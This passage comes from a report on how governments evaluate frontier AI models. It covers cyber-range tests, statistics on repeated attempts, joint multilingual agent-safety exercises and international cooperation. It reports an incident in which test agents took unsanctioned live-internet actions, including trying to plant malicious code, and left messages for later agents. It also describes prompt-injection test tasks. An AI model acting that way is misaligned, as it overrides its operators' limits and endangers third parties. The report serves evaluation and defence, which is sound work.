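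The institute's December results show how uneven progress can be. It tested models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it had spent five months designing, building and securing. The models had to take control of the company's research systems, with no planted weaknesses to find. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The institute cautioned that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration error had made the attack easier. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 in late June and Astra in early September, a gap of about ten weeks, which is less than the shortest delay in the open-weight study.

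The delay also grows while an evaluator waits for the next open model. The institute compared release dates, so a model that was four months behind at release is six months behind two months later if closed models keep improving. The evaluator's own tests then take more time. The comparison also includes only released models, so the real gap is larger if developers were withholding more capable ones.

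An evaluator also cannot learn about the safeguards on closed models by testing open ones. To find out whether a determined user could get past Fable's filters, it would have to test Fable rather than DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute's figure is for cyber tasks only, so an evaluator cannot assume that the same delay applies to biology or chemistry.

Even the figure of 4 to 7 months depends on access to closed models, because someone had to test them to make the comparison. A country without access can use the British estimate for now. If British testers lost access to the newest closed models, they would find it harder to update the estimate, and other governments would know less about how far behind their own tests were.

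## Whether smaller bodies can run credible tests, alone or together

A government that has obtained a frontier model still has to test it well enough to rely on the result. A poor test can do harm, because ministers may conclude that a model lacks an ability that the testers failed to bring out. The British institute has published enough about its cyber tests to show what a good test requires. Most other state evaluation bodies have far fewer people and much less money, so they must choose tests they can run well, share the work, or both.

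### What a credible test takes

In the spring of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, which people would need about 20 hours to do, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The tasks have to resemble the danger the government is worried about. The institute also sets "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. But these tasks test single skills, and a real attack takes dozens of steps across several machines. The Last Ones is more realistic, though it has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could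 attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

A minister can make sense of a model's score by comparing it with a human baseline, which measures how long skilled people take or how well they do. Baselines are expensive because experts have to spend hours or days on each task. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of those tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the institute has few human completion times for them.

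Evaluators also have to draw out a model's full ability (elicitation). A model may fail because it misread the instructions or had too little time to reason. Evaluators try different instructions and settings, but they can overstate a model's ability if they keep adjusting those instructions and settings on the same questions they use for the final score. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network, suggests exploring with two to five questions, using 70% to 80% of the question set for adjustments and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the reported result.

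The amount of computing power a body can pay for affects its test results. The institute let models use up to 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) in each attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit. A body that could pay for only a tenth of that would be testing a weaker attacker. The institute caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do.

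An evaluator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may have to compress the model if they lack enough memory, and compression can make the model less capable. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate any large difference.

Evaluators need secure premises too, especially for unreleased models and for test questions about biological weapons. Even questions that contain no dangerous knowledge may need protection, because a model trained on them would score higher than its abilities justify.

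Finally, evaluators have to replace tests that have become too easy. GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest short-form cyber tasks every time under the cap, and solved the sixth every time without it. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute can no longer use these tasks to tell which model is better, so it is building harder networks with active defences. A small body that spends two years developing one excellent test may find that the newest models all pass it.

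### What ten attempts can show

Models can behave differently each time, so evaluators repeat tests. The first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of each version's success rate, so the true rate may not have doubled.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the 95% interval is

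(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10, (0.6 + 0.192 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. Across many tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate.

The two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both versions could have had the same true rate, say 45%, though the overlap doesn't prove that they did. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two results directly, gives about a 37% chance that two equally good versions would differ by at least this much. Nobody could confidently say from these 20 attempts alone that the later version was better.

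The institute also had evidence from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. The later version was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An institute with only one network would have had to leave the question open or make more attempts. The table shows how the intervals would narrow with more attempts if the success rates stayed at 30% and 60%.

| Attempts with each version | Interval at 30% success | Interval at 60% success | Do they overlap? |
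|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11–60% | 31–83% | Yes |
| 20 | 15–52% | 39–78% | Yes |
| 50 | 19–44% | 46–72% | No |

A body that can run each test only a few times also risks missing a dangerous ability altogether. A model with a true success rate of 30% could still help a criminal who can try fifty times, but it will fail three times in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³), five times in a row about 17% of the time, and ten times in a row about 3% of the time.

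Small bodies can still learn something from a few attempts, because one success proves that a model can do the task, provided the evaluators have read the record and found no cheating. Three failures prove very little, and honest evaluators would say so in their report.

They can also record how far each attempt got. The first version of Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16. These averages give more information than a pass or fail, and a government would want to know when a model that never finishes starts to come close.

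However, more attempts on the same network do not make it more realistic. Fifty attempts on The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that network, but a hospital's network might be much easier or harder.

Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than the price of the attempts. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used all 100 million would cost $1,000, and fifty would cost $50,000, or half a percent of the American centre's annual budget. The tests also need people to build the network, find experts to attack it for comparison and read the records, and these people are harder to get than tokens.

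### How the other bodies compare

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and, judging by press comparisons with the American centre, a budget of roughly $60 million to $80 million a year. Other published budgets range from India's, which started at up to about $2 million, to Japan's one-off supplementary budget, which is close to a year of British funding. Even Japan's institute has a total staff only about a third the size of the British institute's technical staff.

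A body as small as South Korea's, which has six evaluators, cannot cover every danger. It could run existing tests on open-weight models, repeat part of another institute's work, or specialise in one subject. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice on this choice from France's institute, INESIA. INESIA recommends that evaluators first establish which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then begin with light tests and go deeper only if these show a reason to.

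This is sensible advice for deciding what to test, but a first test with little computing power may miss a dangerous capability that appears only after millions of tokens. A small institute that followed the advice would need to give that test enough computing power to catch early signs.

Some useful tests are cheap. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects. One of them, SAfriSenti, used a South African institution's own hardware and some rented machines, without outside funding. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed only about 20 hours of processor time for one of its studies. Both kept control of their methods and results. They tested how well systems work in African settings, which requires much less money and secrecy than testing whether a model can hack into a bank's computers.

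### What the July 2026 incident means for new testers

The British institute's size and experience did not prevent the accident in which one of its test agents tried to plant malicious code. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026, in 10 of 122 attempts. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only an alert person kept the agent from succeeding.

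The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of their test environment. In some attempts, it had also mistakenly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed the agent towards forbidden ones. But agents also misbehaved in some attempts where the instructions were correct.

General security monitoring detected the unusual traffic on the fourth day, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute now plans to restrict internet access to what each test needs, watch tests as they run so it can block an action immediately, and check that every task has a permitted solution. It also wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance the damage it could do.

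A new body could go further by starting with no internet connection and putting copies of the necessary tools inside the test network. This would make some tests less realistic, but a beginner should probably accept that. The body should also keep agents in separate attempts from communicating, because one British agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

Constant monitoring is difficult for a small team. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch day and night takes more than four full-time employees. South Korea would have to use most of its six evaluators. A small body would need an automatic shut-off or have to stop its tests whenever staff went home. Monitoring takes as many people at a small institute as at a large one, which is a reason for several countries to share one secure test facility.

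### The International Network

The main forum for sharing work is the International Network, which its ten members formed in November 2024. Germany is not a separate member, although its institute would be one of Europe's most important.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025, at talks in San Diego. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported that the new name reflected a change of priorities. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers described a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. A narrower aim may help the network survive, since governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how often to repeat a test.

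Its first guide to good practice followed in July 2026. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, but many of its recommendations would suit a small state body equally well. The guide covers tests that use existing questions and are marked by software, but not tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or agent tests such as The Last Ones. The members have therefore started with the easiest tests, and they plan to turn to agents next. They also left open whether evaluators short of money may use cheaper versions of a test, the question that matters most to the smaller members.

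### What the joint tests found

The members have also run tests together. Adan and colleagues had found three published exercises by November 2026. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and the safety of models in different languages. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, and the United States did not take part.

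For the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests in ten languages, and other members judged the answers in languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) includes separate analyses of nine, among them Farsi, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. Kenyan evaluators noticed that models answering in Kiswahili sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. An automated grader that looked for warnings could have mistaken such answers for refusals.

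The agent exercise had two parts. Britain led the work on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of personal information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part led by Singapore in detail. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They tested two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller one with open weights. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools, such as a program for sending messages.

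Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden harmful instruction. The rest were harmless but unclear or risky, such as a request to publish a text that happened to contain a password. Two more models judged whether the agent had behaved safely, and people from the institutes judged the same records.

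By the human count, the larger model passed an average of 46% of the tasks, ranging from about 33% to 57% across languages, and the smaller one passed 23%, ranging from about 14% to 35%. In the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, models passed up to 99% of the tasks in some categories. The figures are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differed, but they suggest that models which refuse a harmful question may still carry out a harmful task.

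A low score did not always mean an agent was dangerous. Agents also failed some harmless tasks, including about 30% of those in English, because they could not use the tools properly. A more capable model might therefore score better without being more cautious.

Each model attempted the tasks only once in each language. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a Wilson interval of about 38% to 54%, which doesn't account for differences between attempts or translation errors. Seah and colleagues note that a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, and they treat the exercise mainly as a way to improve testing methods.

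### Where the teams disagreed

The human judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm, for example about whether an agent should send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some judges were also more willing than others to leave a difficult case unmarked. Better instructions would settle some of these disagreements, but others reflect different views about privacy, and there is no reason to expect every country to agree on those.

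The judging models' verdicts differed from people's more often. The larger model differed from the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than people. In one case they rated a request to transfer money from stolen accounts harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a country whose language has little training data has the most reason to employ its own human judges.

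France objected to instructions that made the judging models work out whether a task was malicious before judging the agent, although the organisers already knew the answer. French evaluators wrote simpler instructions, added a question about failed tools and tried the revised version on a model they ran themselves. South Korea varied a setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant effect on safety. It repeated the test five times at each value, whereas the main exercise had not repeated its runs. These experiments are modest, but they show that smaller institutes can check testing methods.

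### Taking part and being able to test

Joint exercises let countries contribute skills that a large institute lacks. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, and its evaluators could judge Kiswahili answers that British or Singaporean staff could not. Even a large institute is unlikely to have fluent, trained evaluators for nine languages.

But a country can contribute to a test without learning to run one. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests in the agent exercise. No record shows Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is rich, so poverty alone cannot explain the difference, and the published reports do not show whether the two countries chose this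 role.

Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator is independent only if it can choose its methods, run and repeat its tests, and continue the work over time. They recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part. This would be slower and produce more mistakes at first, but without it Kenya would depend on Singapore or Britain to find out whether a new model was more likely to commit the kinds of fraud that worry Kenyans.

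### The French, German and British agreements

Some governments are also arranging cooperation in pairs. On 17 July 2026 France and Germany announced that INESIA would work with the planned German institute, which opened six weeks later. In its conclusions that day, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) promised that the two institutes would share good practice, exchange knowledge and expertise, and contribute to European efforts.

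The two governments issued a separate declaration on AI. According to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026), it calls for strengthening the expertise of the AI Office and taking the cooperation into the EU, NATO and the United Nations. Alliancy interpreted it as a wish for Europe to be able to evaluate models itself rather than leave the job to private laboratories or foreign authorities. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reported that some projects were already under way, but Alliancy noted that the declaration gave no details of operational projects or funding.

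France and Germany have good reasons to go further than promising to exchange knowledge. Both have to build test equipment, both are subject to the AI Act, and neither has the British institute's experience. France's measurement laboratory and computer scientists would complement Germany's two regulators. A shared test network or a joint team would give each country more evaluators, which the promise does not yet do.

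Germany has a similar arrangement with Britain. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the two governments agree to share good practice in evaluation, align research priorities and exchange expertise. This could help Germany more quickly, since Britain already has the tests and has learned from an accident how to contain them. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, stressed that the cooperation would respect the AI Office's powers and would not exclude other partners.

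### How much governments should share

The strongest reason to pool work is that a good test takes about the same effort to build whether one institute uses it or ten do. The British institute spent five months on the network it used for its December 2026 results. If nine other countries each built something similar, they would compete for the same few experts and might produce nine worse versions. Free software from the British institute, such as Inspect, already saves each country from writing its own basic tools.

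Sharing the questions is riskier, because the more institutes hold a secret test, the more likely it is to reach a developer or someone who wants to make a weapon. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the network, Canada's institute wants evaluators to disclose enough about their purpose and methods for others to trust and compare the results, but to hold back sensitive material on weapons, cyberattacks and ways around safeguards. An ally could then check, without seeing the questions, how many attempts the testers made and how they scored them.

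Governments also want to judge models for themselves, because they may not be able to check how a foreign institute reached its findings. That institute might also lose access to a model, stop publishing or come under political pressure, as the American centre has. A country that had given up its own evaluators would then have no replacement.

National interests also shape the shared work. NIST says American participation in the network aims to reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Other members may share those aims, but a French or Kenyan official could reasonably ask who decides which values a test reflects.

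Countries lose little by relying on each other's results when a test measures a matter of fact, such as whether a model has taken over a simulated network, because any competent team can check the result from the record. Other tests depend partly on values, such as whether an agent should send a patient's name to a doctor. For these, countries can share the tasks and records but mark the answers themselves.

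If ten national institutes each wanted to test a model separately for several weeks before release, the developer would have to give them all access at once, delay the release or turn some away. It would probably favour the largest institutes, and the smaller ones would lose the access that made their tests worthwhile.

Separate tests of the same model can also appear to contradict each other. An institute that allowed 2.5 million tokens might report that a model could not complete an attack, while another that allowed 100 million reported that it could. Both reports would be correct, but a developer could quote the reassuring one, and a minister might not notice the different token limits. Common rules for reporting the number of attempts, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards would prevent much of this confusion without requiring institutes to use the same test.

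Using different methods is worth some extra cost, because if all ten members relied on a single test, they could all miss the same mistake. A practical division of work would have the larger institutes build expensive tests and run them many times, while the smaller ones repeat a sample with their own settings and add local languages and risks. Each smaller institute would need a few people who can run a model and recognise a weak result. South Korea's work in the 2025 exercise suggests that a small institute can do this, at least with open-weight models.

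The EU has the most immediate use for common methods. Its code of practice requires developers to show that their evaluations measure what they are supposed to, apply outside the test and give the same result when repeated. If the AI Office accepted tests that followed the network's methods, a developer might satisfy European and other governments with the same evidence. Governments could still respond to that evidence differently. For example, Germany might warn its hospitals about a model that the Commission restricted and the American government promoted.
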